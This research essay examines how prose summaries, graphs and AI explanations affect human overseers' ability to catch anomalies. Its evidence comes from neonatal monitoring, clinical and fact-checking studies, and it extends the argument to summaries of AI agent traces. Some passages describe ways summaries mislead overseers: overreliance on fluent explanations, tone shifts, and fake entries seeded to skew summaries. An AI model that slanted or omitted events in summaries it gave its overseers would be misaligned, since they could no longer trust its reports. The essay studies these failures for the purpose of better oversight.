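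Tscholl and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in Visual Patient, their animated figure of a patient whose skin turns purple when blood oxygen is low. It reduces each vital sign to two or three categories, such as too low, normal and too high. The version they reviewed could not show trends, although a slow change is often the first warning of trouble. They recommend using it alongside the usual numbers.

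Even a picture that keeps the exact values can hide a change. Andrade and colleagues describe a commercial anaesthesia machine that could plot six vital signs as the corners of a hexagon, which distorted when a reading moved away from its ideal value. In a test, 13 anaesthesia residents noticed changes better with the hexagon than with numbers alone. But to make a healthy patient look like a regular hexagon, the designers had to give every vital sign an axis of the same length, so a dangerous change in one sign could move its corner less than a similarly serious change in another. The manufacturer dropped the hexagon from its next machine because few customers used it.

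Choosing what to show is a problem for visual displays as well as for prose, because a designer who sets a cut-off or a scale decides in advance which changes an overseer will easily see.

### Displays on the ward

Trend graphs involve much less interpretation than prose summaries, and a randomised trial has tested whether they help patients. Cunningham, Deere and colleagues, in *A randomized, controlled trial of computerized physiologic trend monitoring*, studied newborns admitted to a 12-cot intensive care unit between January 1991 and September 1993. For the first week of life, some babies had a continuous trend display, some had none, and others had one on alternate days. The researchers found no significant benefit on any of the many outcomes they measured, including time on a ventilator, deaths and development at one to four years of age.

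The staff nevertheless accepted the system, and their questionnaires indicated that it had improved their understanding of newborn physiology. That may have weakened the comparison, because if the same staff looked after babies in every group, what they learned from the screens could also have helped babies who had no screen. Jon Meliones, an intensive care doctor at Duke University, offered another explanation in *Study casts doubt on some high-tech ICU investments*, that staff generally take in trends as they occur, however the data is presented.

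A simpler reason, suggested by Alberdi and colleagues' observations, is that most staff rarely used the display. One of the researchers sat in the Simpson unit for eight sessions, 13.5 hours in all, and noted what people did. Using the trend display made up 4.5% of junior doctors' recorded activities, 5% of nurses' and 13.5% of senior doctors'. Hunter and colleagues' claim that junior staff spent about 5% of their time looking at displays appears to come from these figures, which are shares of activities, not of time. In six of the eight sessions, no junior doctor used the display. Yet 65% of the staff interviewed had said they used it constantly or most of the time.

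When junior staff did use the system, they seemed to be looking for support for decisions they had already made without it. Only a quarter of the interviewees had received any training on it. All the senior doctors said they could recognise at least some sensor artefacts from the screen alone, but only a third of the junior doctors said the same. Some staff, when asked how to improve the system, wanted it to automatically pick out and summarise the important events in a baby's history.

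The trial shows that putting data in front of people is not enough. A graph can show every cue and still fail because nobody looks at it. People might not open a prose summary either, and the trial did not include one, so it provides no evidence that prose would have done better.

*Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring* describes another trial, which had a better result. Researchers randomly assigned infants of very low birth weight in nine hospitals to monitoring with or without a heart rate measure displayed to staff. The measure can give early warning of infection, and staff could respond to it as they saw fit. Over the next 120 days, 8.1% of the infants with the display died, compared with 10.2% of those without it (p = 0.04). This is strong evidence that a display can change what happens to patients. But the software had already analysed the heart rate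 for signs of illness, so the result supports giving staff a well-chosen warning more than giving them the raw readings.

### Readers differ in how well they use graphs

Overseers can judge the data for themselves only if they can read the display. Researchers gave 195 home care nurses in the United States an online test that showed each nurse data in one of four formats. The nurses answered 88% of questions correctly with bar graphs, 81% with tables and 77% with line graphs, but only 41% with spider graphs, which plot several measures on axes around a common centre. Nurses who were weak with both numbers and graphs understood less in every format. Being good with graphs seemed to help even those who were weak with numbers.

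Meulenbroeks, Urwin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising data visualisation formats for reporting medication-related care quality indicators*, found a similar pattern when they showed 42 people working in Australian aged care invented figures on antipsychotic drug use in 15 care homes. Of the participants, 81% read the table correctly and 79% the bar chart, but only 40% could read a funnel plot, which sets each home's rate against its size and marks how far from the average a home can be before it stands out. Each format had one to three questions, so small differences mean little. The low score for funnel plots is still a problem, because a small home can have a high rate by chance and the plot is meant to help readers allow for that.

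The obvious remedy, matching the display to the reader, may be difficult. In *The effect of adding visual summaries to data visualizations on patient judgments*, a study of people judging blood pressure control, the researchers expected a simple traffic-light display to suit people with poor graph skills and a finer colour gradient to suit those with good ones, but the results did not show this. Neither the nurses nor the aged care staff saw a prose version of the data, so it is unclear whether the weaker readers would have understood one better.

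### Deciding whether to stop a trial

Doctors who run a clinical trial often look at the results informally between the planned statistical analyses. If one treatment seems much better than the other, they have to decide whether to stop and run an unplanned analysis or keep enrolling patients. *Influence of data display formats on physician investigators' decisions* (Elting, Martin and colleagues, 1999) reports an experiment in which 34 physicians who were conducting cancer trials at a centre in Houston faced this oversight decision.

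Each physician saw the same data four times, presented as the results of four unrelated trials. The formats were a table, pie charts, a stacked bar graph and an icon display with a small block for each patient. One treatment had worked in 88% of patients and the other in 62%, and the researchers randomly varied which one they labelled as new. If the treatments were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large only about twice in a thousand trials. The displays did not give this probability, but the researchers considered the gap large enough that stopping the trial for an analysis was always the correct decision.

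| Display | Correct decisions | Physicians who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Icons | 82% | 0 |
| Table | 68% | 21 |
| Pie charts | 56% | 5 |
| Bar graph | 56% (43% in the abstract) | 8 |

The paper gives the bar graph's figure as 43% in its abstract and 56% in its results section. The second is almost certainly right, because 19 of 34 physicians is 56%, and no whole number out of 34 rounds to 43%.

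The physicians did significantly better with icons than with pie charts or bar graphs, but the icons' lead over tables could easily be due to chance (P = 0.17). They took about 35 seconds with every display. None of them preferred the icons, and eight were openly contemptuous of them. As in the experiment by Law and colleagues, participants did not prefer the format they performed best with.

The experiment gives some support for letting people see the pattern for themselves, but it could not measure false alarms because stopping was correct in every case. The icons may have helped the physicians recognise a real difference, or may only have made them more willing to stop. Elting and colleagues acknowledge that icons might lead people to overreact to unimportant differences, and that their design could not test this. They also did not test prose.

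The physicians' accuracy varied more with the rate shown in a table than with the type of display. Some physicians saw a table with the percentage of patients who had responded to each treatment, and others saw one with the percentage in whom it had failed. With failure rates, 93% made the correct decision, compared with 47% with response rates (P = 0.004). The groups were small, and the percentages fit 14 physicians out of 15 and nine out of 19. But the gap between these two tables, which give equivalent facts, was 46 percentage points, compared with 26 between the best and worst displays. The icons' lead over tables also depended on which rate the table gave, since physicians who saw failure rates did at least as well as those who saw icons.

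Elting and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. The ratios between the rates may also have contributed. The treatments are 26 points apart either way, but a 38% failure rate is about three times a 12% rate, while an 88% response rate is only 1.4 times a 62% rate.

So format and framing can change an oversight decision even without prose. Elting and colleagues also cite research showing that maternity staff intervened more or less often depending on the scale of the axes on the charts they used to follow labour. A designer has to choose a scale and a rate, just as a language model has to choose its words, and the overseer may not notice the effect. None of the 34 physicians remarked that the four trials looked alike, and six said the data differed so much that it was meaningless to compare the displays.

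## The view that fluent prose invites unearned trust

A language model writes smoothly whether its facts are right or wrong. Critics see this as the main danger of machine-written summaries, because readers take fluency, detail and coherence as signs that a text is accurate. BT-45's clumsy sentences about babies in intensive care, by contrast, looked like the work of a limited program.

That habit works reasonably well with human writers. A nurse who can give a detailed, coherent account of a night shift was probably paying attention, and a muddled account is a reason to ask questions. Coherence is a much weaker sign of reliability in text from a language model, which can invent a blood result in the same tone it uses for a real one. If the critics are right, the narrative that made expert text useful in the neonatal experiments would also make a bad summary harder to detect.

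The neonatal experiments and the weather game could not test this, because they had no planted errors for readers to notice. The best evidence comes from experiments on AI advice.

### Doctors reading X-rays with AI explanations

For *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

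Participants saw 20 of the X-rays with the AI's suggestion alone and 20 with a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. Another 20 came with a short written explanation, and the last 20 with both. The researchers presented these as four different AI systems, but the same image classifier made all the suggestions.

Three experienced radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right and rated how much correct information each explanation contained. A right suggestion could come with a poor explanation, and the AI could also support a wrong suggestion, such as bleeding in the lungs, with accurate observations.

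Averaged over cases, the four formats did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, participants given only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those given text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those given only a map. Wrong suggestions did the most damage when the explanation was relatively accurate. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, the same readiness to agree helped them. They were 6.6 points more accurate with text alone than with maps alone, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both.

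Text made people more willing to agree with the AI but not noticeably better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, which looks like a change in criterion in signal detection theory. They agreed with 67.3% of suggestions when they had text, against an average of 63.8% with the other formats. The AI was right 70% of the time, so neither rate was too high, and the problem was which suggestions people accepted.

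Participants also rated how useful each explanation was. When they correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated less accurate saliency maps as more useful. A map that highlights a shoulder when the suggestion is pneumonia is plainly wrong and exposes the error. Ratings of text explanations did not show this pattern, probably because a poor sentence in the style of a radiology report looks much like a good one.

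The combination of text and map did best when a right suggestion came with a good explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a poor one. The accuracy figures below are for those cases. They come from the researchers' statistical model, and three of them are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| | Accuracy when explanation matched suggestion | Time per X-ray | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
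|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone | 77.3% | 36.0 s | 2.98 |
| Saliency map | 79.1% | 39.6 s | 3.11 |
| Text | 76.5% | 42.8 s | 1.85 |
| Text and map | 83.6% | 43.1 s | 2.05 |

Adding a map does not fully solve the problem. Accuracy with both formats fell by 3.9 points when a wrong suggestion came with a good explanation or a right one came with a poor explanation, though that could be chance (p = 0.06).

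Participants liked text best and maps least, but again they did not do best with the format they preferred. They also estimated that the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

The effects were modest, and some of the differences were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, though the advantage of the combination in the table remained significant. The AI, a 2022 design, was also weak by current standards. It had learned to write explanations from sentences in real radiology reports, including their tone of certainty. A 2026 model would probably be right more often, but its wrong explanations might also be more convincing.

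### Evidence without a conclusion

Kayser and colleagues compared text with pictures, so their experiment can't separate the effect of reading prose from the effect of reading an argument. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), came closer to separating the two. It studied what the researchers call amplified oversight, in which AI helps people supervise AI systems that may be more capable than the people supervising them.

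Online workers judged whether single sentences from a Google chatbot's answers were accurate. The researchers had built an assistant from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. It searched the web, copied out relevant quotations, explained in prose what they implied, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The workers were split into ten groups of about 72 people. Nine groups saw different versions or parts of this output, and the tenth worked without help. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where it was right only about 60% of the time.

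| What participants saw | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% figure does not appear in the paper's text, but it follows from the other figures in that row. The full explanation helped a lot when the assistant was right and hurt a lot when it was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Of the forms of help, only search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

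Participants overrelied on the full explanation even though the researchers had repeatedly warned them that it could mislead, and offering a bonus for accuracy did not stop them. Showing two explanations supporting opposite verdicts prevented overreliance, but participants then did no better than they did without help.

The quotations were also text, so people can evidently read text without overtrusting it. A summariser for a hospital or a network could quote the relevant log entries and leave the conclusion to the overseer. But the result depends on the quality of the quotations. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence the assistant found may have been sound even when its verdict was wrong. An assistant that quoted only the lines supporting a wrong conclusion could do more harm.

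The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, workers from the same pool, now more experienced, judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and a version with the verdict and stated confidence made people significantly less accurate. Most professional overseers are experienced, so the later round may better predict how they would respond.

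### Two suggested answers

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a different form of help, given by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Jain led this study as well. The questions came from exams, long documents, web searches and transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving someone. On the questions where the model was least confident, 46 online workers saw its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. The researchers compared these workers' answers with those of people who had no help on the same 122 questions.

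| | Without help | With two suggested answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (p = 0.213) |

The suggestions raised accuracy on these questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

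Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but the accuracy figures do not show that the suggestions did any harm. Participants were slightly more accurate with them even when the model's main answer was wrong, perhaps because the second suggestion was sometimes right. The questions were also so hard that people working alone got few right, so accuracy could not have fallen much. The figures better support the conclusion that the suggestions did little to help people catch the AI's errors. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, accuracy clearly fell when people read a wrong explanation.

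Both studies selected cases by the model's own confidence. Xu and colleagues found that stating this confidence in a summary would not have warned overseers of likely errors on the transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants, because it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Summaries that change the tone

A summary can also mislead through its tone, even when every statement in it is true. In its review of earlier research, *CogBias* (2026) describes framing effects in people as robust and moderate in size, with examples from medicine, shopping and public policy. Among the cancer physicians in Houston, the share who decided correctly nearly doubled when a table showed failure rates instead of response rates.

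Alessa, Somane and colleagues at first measured only how often language models changed the tone of a text, assuming that this would affect readers. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), added a test with 70 people. Some read product reviews and others a model's summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. The abstract describes this as 32% more likely, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes summary readers about 1.6 times as likely to say they would buy.

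UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the researchers picked reviews whose summaries had drastically changed the tone, such as from negative to positive. The test therefore shows how far an extreme change can sway readers, and an average summary would probably have much less effect. In the earlier version of the study, only 1.4% to 2.2% of review summaries, depending on the model, turned a negative review positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably put buyers off. In summaries of news interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions. The models changed the tone fairly often, but not always to a more positive one.

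A newer model was no more faithful. During peer review, Alessa and colleagues reported that Gemma 3, an open model Google released in 2025, changed the tone of 26.5% of product reviews and 41.9% of interviews, compared with 16.0% and 24.8% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. These figures do not cover the leading models of 2026.

The measure is also crude because it gives each text a single label, although many texts express mixed sentiment. In one of the paper's examples, a customer likes a tablet's apps and wallpapers but finds the storage too small and decides to return it. The summary includes all of this, yet the review was labeled neutral and the summary negative. Someone deciding whether to buy the tablet would arguably learn what they needed from the summary.

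For monitoring, it matters whether summaries change the tone of every report equally. *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of research slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews raised the sentiment score by up to 0.4 for bad hotels but only 0.2 for good ones. An experienced doctor could learn to allow for a summariser that made every night shift sound slightly better than it was. But if it made the worst shifts sound better by the largest amount, the doctor would find it harder to tell bad nights from ordinary ones. That would lower the doctor's sensitivity as well as their willingness to act.

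Someone could also influence a summary by adding entries to the record it draws on, as online reviews show. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give fake reviews too much weight because the software looks for common themes and fake reviews tend to resemble one another. In another version of the paper, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, they find that sellers who manipulated their reviews gained more in sales rank than their competitors after Amazon introduced the summaries. This suggests that the summaries affected purchases, although sales ranks can change for other reasons. Overseers face a similar risk wherever the people or systems they monitor can add repetitive entries to the record.

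### Slanted titles and words for probability

Text can change what people take from a chart, so putting the data beside a written summary may not be enough of a safeguard. In 2019, Ha-Kyung Kong, Zhicheng Liu and Karrie Karahalios reported experiments in which a chart's title emphasised a different message from the chart itself, or contradicted it. When people later recalled the chart's message, their answers matched the title more often than the data. Most of them also considered the chart impartial.

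This is compatible with the benefit that Kayser and colleagues found from combining text with a map. Their participants made each decision with the map in front of them, whereas Kong and her colleagues tested what people remembered. A nurse who reads a summary next to a graph may notice a mismatch and still pass on the summary's version at the next handover.

Prose also often replaces a number with a word, and people interpret such words very differently. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, described a 1951 intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65/35 in favour of an attack, but the odds his colleagues had in mind when they agreed on the wording ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

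If a ward summary includes the words "infection is possible", one doctor might read "possible" as a 10% chance and wait, while another reads it as 40% and starts treatment. Fixed phrases, like those in the official weather guidelines, help only if readers know what range of probabilities each one stands for, so printing the probability next to the word is safer.

### Does evidence about advice apply to summaries?

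Supporters of prose summaries can reply that these experiments mostly tested advice. In the X-ray and fact-checking studies, readers were given text supporting an answer and had to decide whether to accept that answer. A descriptive summary might report that a baby's oxygen saturation fell twice and leave the decision to the nurse, with no recommendation to overrely on.

The fact-checking study gives this reply some support. When the assistant was wrong, participants did significantly worse than people working alone only if they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its stated confidence. Those who saw the reasoning without a verdict did slightly worse, but not significantly so. This support is limited because each group was fairly small, and the effect of at least one other version was close to significant.

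Players in the weather game who saw only text had low confidence, which also suggests that prose does not simply make people overconfident. But the game measured how confident players were in their own choices, not how much they trusted a faulty text.

Description is hard to keep separate from advice in practice. "Saturation recovered from both dips" contains no recommendation, but it reads as reassurance. The neonatal experiments kept the two apart only by banning interpretation, a rule that Hunter and colleagues did not think a working system needed. When a language model is asked for a useful summary, the result will often include interpretation, and the evidence about advice then applies fairly directly.

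Readers of summaries may also have less chance to catch an error than the participants in these experiments. The doctors had the X-ray on the screen, and the fact-checkers could search the web. An overseer who receives only a summary has nothing to compare it with, so a fabricated blood result would look the same as a real one. But the AI was wrong in 30% of the X-ray cases and about 40% of the difficult fact-checking cases. A good summariser would make fewer errors, so trusting it would do less harm on average, though its readers would also have less reason to watch for the rare serious one.

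None of these experiments isolated fluency. Text differed from saliency maps in content as well as form, and the full explanations in the fact-checking study added conclusions as well as smoother prose. A direct test would give overseers the same facts and the same planted errors as a polished paragraph and as a plain list. If they caught fewer errors in the paragraph, fluency would be the cause, but if they caught equally few in both, rewriting summaries in a plainer style would not help them catch more.

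## Which events a summary leaves out, and whether readers notice

An overseer who reads only a summary can't act on an anomaly it omits. A summariser may handle common problems well but omit one kind nearly every time, and an average score can hide this. After the neonatal experiment with BT-45, Reiter and colleagues examined which decisions had been worse.

### BT-45's results by type of action

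Each of the 24 scenarios had one main action that the baby needed. There were eight kinds of action, counting "no action" as one, and three scenarios of each kind. The breakdown gives these average scores:

| Main action needed | Computer text | Expert text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.22 | 0.59 | −0.37 |
| Manage temperature | 0.33 | 0.55 | −0.22 |
| No action | 0.43 | 0.61 | −0.18 |
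| Remove breathing tube | 0.12 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Adjust CPAP (pressurised air that supports breathing) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.23 | 0.22 | +0.01 |
| Clear the airway by suction | 0.42 | 0.34 | +0.08 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.10 |

BT-45's text scored slightly higher than the experts' in the last five rows, averaging 0.34 against 0.30. Its whole deficit came from the first three rows, with monitoring equipment contributing the most. Someone who saw only the overall averages would have concluded that BT-45 was a little worse than the experts in every row.

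The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks in the table. Each row rests on three records, so one or two awkward ones could account for much of a gap. Reiter and colleagues also picked out the three weak rows after seeing the results. They report that scores differed between kinds of action (p < 0.001), but that could happen simply because some decisions are harder than others. It would have been more relevant to test whether the gap between the two texts differed between kinds of action. A better reason to believe the pattern is that the texts contain a plausible cause for each weak row.

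### A baby with faulty sensors

The three failed attempts to insert a line into a baby's vein come from a record that runs from 13:30 to 14:10. Readings from the skin sensors swung widely, with oxygen reaching an implausibly high 19.2 kilopascals and carbon dioxide dropping to 0.4. At 14:04 the chest temperature rose to 40°C and then fell to 28.5°C. A baby's chest does not warm and cool that much within minutes, so the probe had probably come loose.

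The baby mainly needed someone to adjust the monitoring equipment. The answer key also listed calming the baby, managing its temperature and analysing a blood sample as appropriate. It listed 12 other actions as inappropriate, including a blood transfusion and an X-ray.

The experts' text gave the extreme oxygen and carbon dioxide values, described the temperature's rise and fall, and mentioned "several episodes of artefact" in the oxygen saturation trace. BT-45's text included one oxygen spike, to 14.8, and a spike in chest temperature to 40.5. It left out the temperature's fall to 28.5 and did not describe anything as an artefact. A nurse reading it could easily have worried about a fever without suspecting the probe.

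BT-45 correctly classified the very high oxygen reading as an artefact, but its rules gave artefacts low importance, so the text left the reading out. Better signal analysis would not have helped, because it would have led the program to leave out sensor faults more consistently.

The rule is sensible most of the time, since a list of sensor faults is clutter when a baby needs its breathing tube removed. But an event's importance depends on the decision the overseer faces, and BT-45 ranked events without information about that decision. Reiter and colleagues considered having the program first diagnose whether staff should attend to the baby or to the sensors, and then fit the text to the diagnosis. They were unsure whether this was feasible or even desirable. If the diagnosis were wrong, the program could leave out the evidence against it. A simpler safeguard would be a line in every summary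 giving the number of suspected artefacts on each sensor.

A summary of an AI agent's trace could have the same problem. Error messages from an unreliable tool are usually clutter, but if that tool runs the agent's tests, they may be the most important lines in the trace.

The experts also usually left out artefacts. Van der Meulen and colleagues give the example of a reading that drops to zero because a probe has fallen off. The experts included artefacts in this scenario, presumably because they could see that they mattered. But the clinicians who wrote the texts had also written the answer key, so they may have known beforehand that the scenario was about the sensors, whereas BT-45's developers did not know which records the experiment would use. The score of 0.59 may therefore overstate how well a human writer would do with an unfamiliar record. Reiter and colleagues also chose this example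 because BT-45's text was relatively poor, so it shows how the program failed rather than how it usually performed.

### Slow changes and quiet periods

In the temperature scenarios, BT-45 often separated the relevant readings, as it did with the baby whose body was warm and whose foot was cooling. Across all 24 scenarios, 18 paragraphs of BT-45's text mentioned one temperature without the other, compared with three paragraphs of expert text.

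The program was also poor at detecting patterns that lasted minutes instead of seconds, such as slow changes in temperature. It therefore missed some changes during signal analysis, before content selection began. A developer can find an artefact with a low importance score by reading through the scores, but can't find an undetected drift this way because the program never scored it.

The "no action" scenarios failed for another reason. When a baby is stable, a nurse most needs to know that the readings held steady for the whole period, but BT-45 was built to report events and had no good way to sum up a reading over 45 minutes. A list of small rises and falls with no overall statement can make a stable period look eventful. Staff probably lost points here by acting when they should have left the baby alone, so an omission can cause false alarms as well as missed problems.

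### Graphs and overlap with the experts

People who favour showing overseers the data itself should expect graphs to do best where BT-45 did worst, because a trace that jumps to 19 and back is hard to overlook. But graphs could instead do worst there, since junior staff often fail to recognise artefacts on them.

The published scores don't show whether readers notice anomalies in graphs that the text leaves out. The breakdown by Reiter and colleagues covers only the two kinds of text. Van der Meulen and colleagues report scores for graphs overall and by staff group, but not by main action, which they treated like any other appropriate action. Every participant saw one scenario of each kind as a graph, so the experiment collected the necessary data, and a reanalysis would have taken little extra work.

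Reiter and colleagues measured how much the events mentioned in the machine-written and expert-written texts overlapped. On a scale where 1 means identical selections, the average overlap was only 0.21. But the gap in decision scores was not reliably smaller where the overlap was larger. A machine-written text could leave out much of what the experts mentioned and still support decisions about as good as those made with the experts' text.

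A likely explanation is that an overlap score counts all events equally, even though one decisive event matters more than ten minor ones. It is also unclear how low 0.21 is, because Reiter and colleagues don't report how much the three clinicians' separate first drafts agreed.

### The chance of catching an anomaly

A simple formula helps to show how a summary can be better on average and still make one kind of anomaly much harder to catch:

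$$P(\text{caught}) = m\,r + (1-m)\,s\,f$$

Here *m* is the chance that the summary mentions the anomaly, and *r* is the chance that the reader acts on the mention. If the summary leaves the anomaly out, *s* is the chance that the reader opens the record anyway, and *f* is the chance that they then find it there.

Suppose that *r* is 0.9, *s* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.5, and that a summary mentions ordinary anomalies 80% of the time but one type, such as sensor faults, only 10% of the time. If that type makes up a fifth of all anomalies, the results are as follows. The figures are illustrative, including the 50% for someone who works from the record alone.

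| | Caught with summary | Caught from record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary anomaly (*m* = 0.8) | 73% | 50% |
| Type usually dropped (*m* = 0.1) | 13.5% | 50% |
| All anomalies | 61% | 50% |

Reporting only the bottom row would make the summary look better. With these numbers, the summary does better on average until the type of anomaly it leaves out makes up about 39% of all anomalies.

Out of 100 anomalies, an overseer with summaries misses about 18 fewer ordinary ones than an overseer with the record, but seven more of the type that summaries leave out. The record is therefore the better choice if missing an anomaly of that type is more than about two and a half times as bad as missing an ordinary one.

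The formula also gives some idea of which remedies would help. Training readers to act on every mention would raise the catch rate for the dropped type only from 13.5% to 14.5%. Persuading them to open the record half the time would raise it to 31.5%, but that would use up much of the time the summary was meant to save. Getting the summariser to mention that type half the time would raise it to 47.5%. Changing what the summariser selects is therefore the most effective remedy, provided that someone knows what it drops, but opening the record is the only remedy that also covers anomalies nobody has thought to test for.

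The formula counts only hits, not false alarms. It also treats *s* as fixed, but people who find a summary reliable will probably open the record less often. A developer who improved how the summary selects ordinary anomalies could then make the ones it leaves out even harder to catch.

In the BT-45 experiment *s* was zero, because participants who had the text could not open the graphs. They also could not look at the baby, whereas a nurse at the bedside might see that a probe was hanging loose. The score of 0.22 for monitoring equipment is therefore probably worse than it would be on a ward. However, Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest that computer text could brief a senior doctor who is elsewhere. That doctor would depend on the text nearly as much as the participants did.

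### What makes a reader suspect a gap

Readers could sometimes tell from BT-45's text that something was missing. In its text for the record with the faulty sensors, the oxygen level suddenly decreased to 8.1 and, two sentences later, suddenly decreased to 9.3. Participants rightly complained that this made no sense. BT-45 had left out a rise to about 19 between the two falls.

Reiter and colleagues call this a problem of continuity, by analogy with film scenes that do not fit together. The experts' text for the same baby had a similar slip: the toe temperature "fell" to 35.4 and later "fell" to 35.7. But no participant complained about continuity in the expert texts. The researchers suspected that readers notice a contradiction more easily when the two statements are close together.

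These readers could tell that something was missing, but not what. Most omissions, however, leave no contradiction. If a summary describes one fall in saturation and leaves out a second, deeper one, its sentences are still consistent with each other. A language model that turned BT-45's events into smooth prose would probably also remove the contradictions, perhaps by writing that oxygen "settled at around 9". The text would be more pleasant to read, but readers would have one less reason to open the record.

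Readers can also notice an omission because they already know what happened. The nurses who pointed out missing content in BT-Nurse's summaries were caring for the babies described. But summaries are mainly for people who were not there, and those readers can't easily tell what is missing.

### Counting errors in language-model summaries

Hand-written rules let Reiter and colleagues trace an omission to its cause. When a language model writes the summary, researchers mostly have to count errors in the finished text, and the results depend heavily on how they count.

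The choice of unit alone can make a large difference. Suppose that 1.5% of a model's sentences contain a fabrication and that errors strike sentences independently. In a summary of 20 sentences, the chance of at least one fabrication is

$$1 - 0.985^{20} \approx 26\%$$

Two studies could therefore report rates of 1.5% and 26% for the same model. This may help explain the wide range of published rates that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites.

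*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested models on reports of thrombectomy, a procedure in which doctors remove a clot from an artery in the brain. Four models each had a fabrication rate between 23% and 25%. About 45% of the fabrications were about which side the blocked vessel was on, and 31% were about which vessel the doctors had reopened. One summary described a successful procedure as unsuccessful. These errors are serious, and a reader without the original report would have little chance of spotting them, because a summary that names the wrong side reads as smoothly as a correct one. Some of the models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 would probably make fewer such mistakes.

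Some errors are easy to fix. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, researchers had a model write 25 German discharge summaries and found an average of 2.84 mistakes per summary. A third of the summaries gave the wrong age for the patient, because the model had to calculate it from two dates. Ordinary software can calculate the age first and pass it to the model.

The lengths of those summaries suggest a problem that is harder to fix. In the section on treatment and the course of the stay, physicians wrote an average of 2,047 characters (standard deviation 1,248), while the model wrote 886 (standard deviation 158). The physicians apparently wrote far more about some patients than others, while the model wrote roughly the same amount about everyone. Shorter text is not necessarily worse, since doctors' prose can be padded. But summaries of nearly constant length will tend to leave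 out more when more has happened, and omissions are most likely to matter in eventful stays.

To count omissions, someone has to decide what the summary should have contained. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines an omission as information in the reference text that was necessary for safe care but missing from the output. Its researchers gave no rates because they found such errors too hard to label reliably. To find examples, they looked partly among texts that shared few words with the reference, then selected those with safety-relevant errors. This is reasonable, but searching for low overlap could miss a summary that lacked only the word "not", because it would share nearly all its words with the reference.

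In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers compared summaries by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 with the emergency physicians' original notes. They found fabrications and omissions of clinically relevant information. Different types of error seemed to occur in different parts of the summaries, which could help a doctor who has time to check only part of a draft. Individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. This is mildly reassuring about the typical error, but the average would also be low if there were many trivial errors and a few dangerous ones.

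Few researchers have looked at harm from summaries. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues of 30 studies of medical summarisation, of which only one analysed the risk to patients and only two tested the model on data from other institutions or populations. The paper also cites a more favourable result from Van Veen and colleagues, who found models' summaries of radiology reports and clinical records equal to experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. The experts' summaries were better in the other 19%. We can't tell whether those cases matter without knowing whether they shared a type of omission, as BT-45's failures did.

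### People leave events out too

Supporters of machine summaries can reply that human accounts also leave out a great deal. On a neonatal ward, researchers can check this by comparing staff notes with the sensor record.

In *Under-recognition of alarms in a neonatal intensive care unit* (2013), Brockmann, Wiechers and colleagues compared nurses' notes of alarms with recordings of 21 preterm babies with apnoea (pauses in breathing). Doctors usually decide how to treat apnoea from the alarms that nurses write down. The researchers recorded the babies' breathing, oxygen and heart rate continuously and filmed them for 24 hours. The nurses did not know that anyone would compare their notes with these recordings.

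The sensors registered 968 falls in oxygen saturation to below 80%, and the nurses noted 223 (23%) of them. The video showed nurses intervening 225 times, and the notes included 87 (39%) of those interventions. The figures in the paper's abstract for episodes of slow heart rate are inconsistent, because the number noted is given as 133 of 415, which is 32%, but the percentage is given as 60%.

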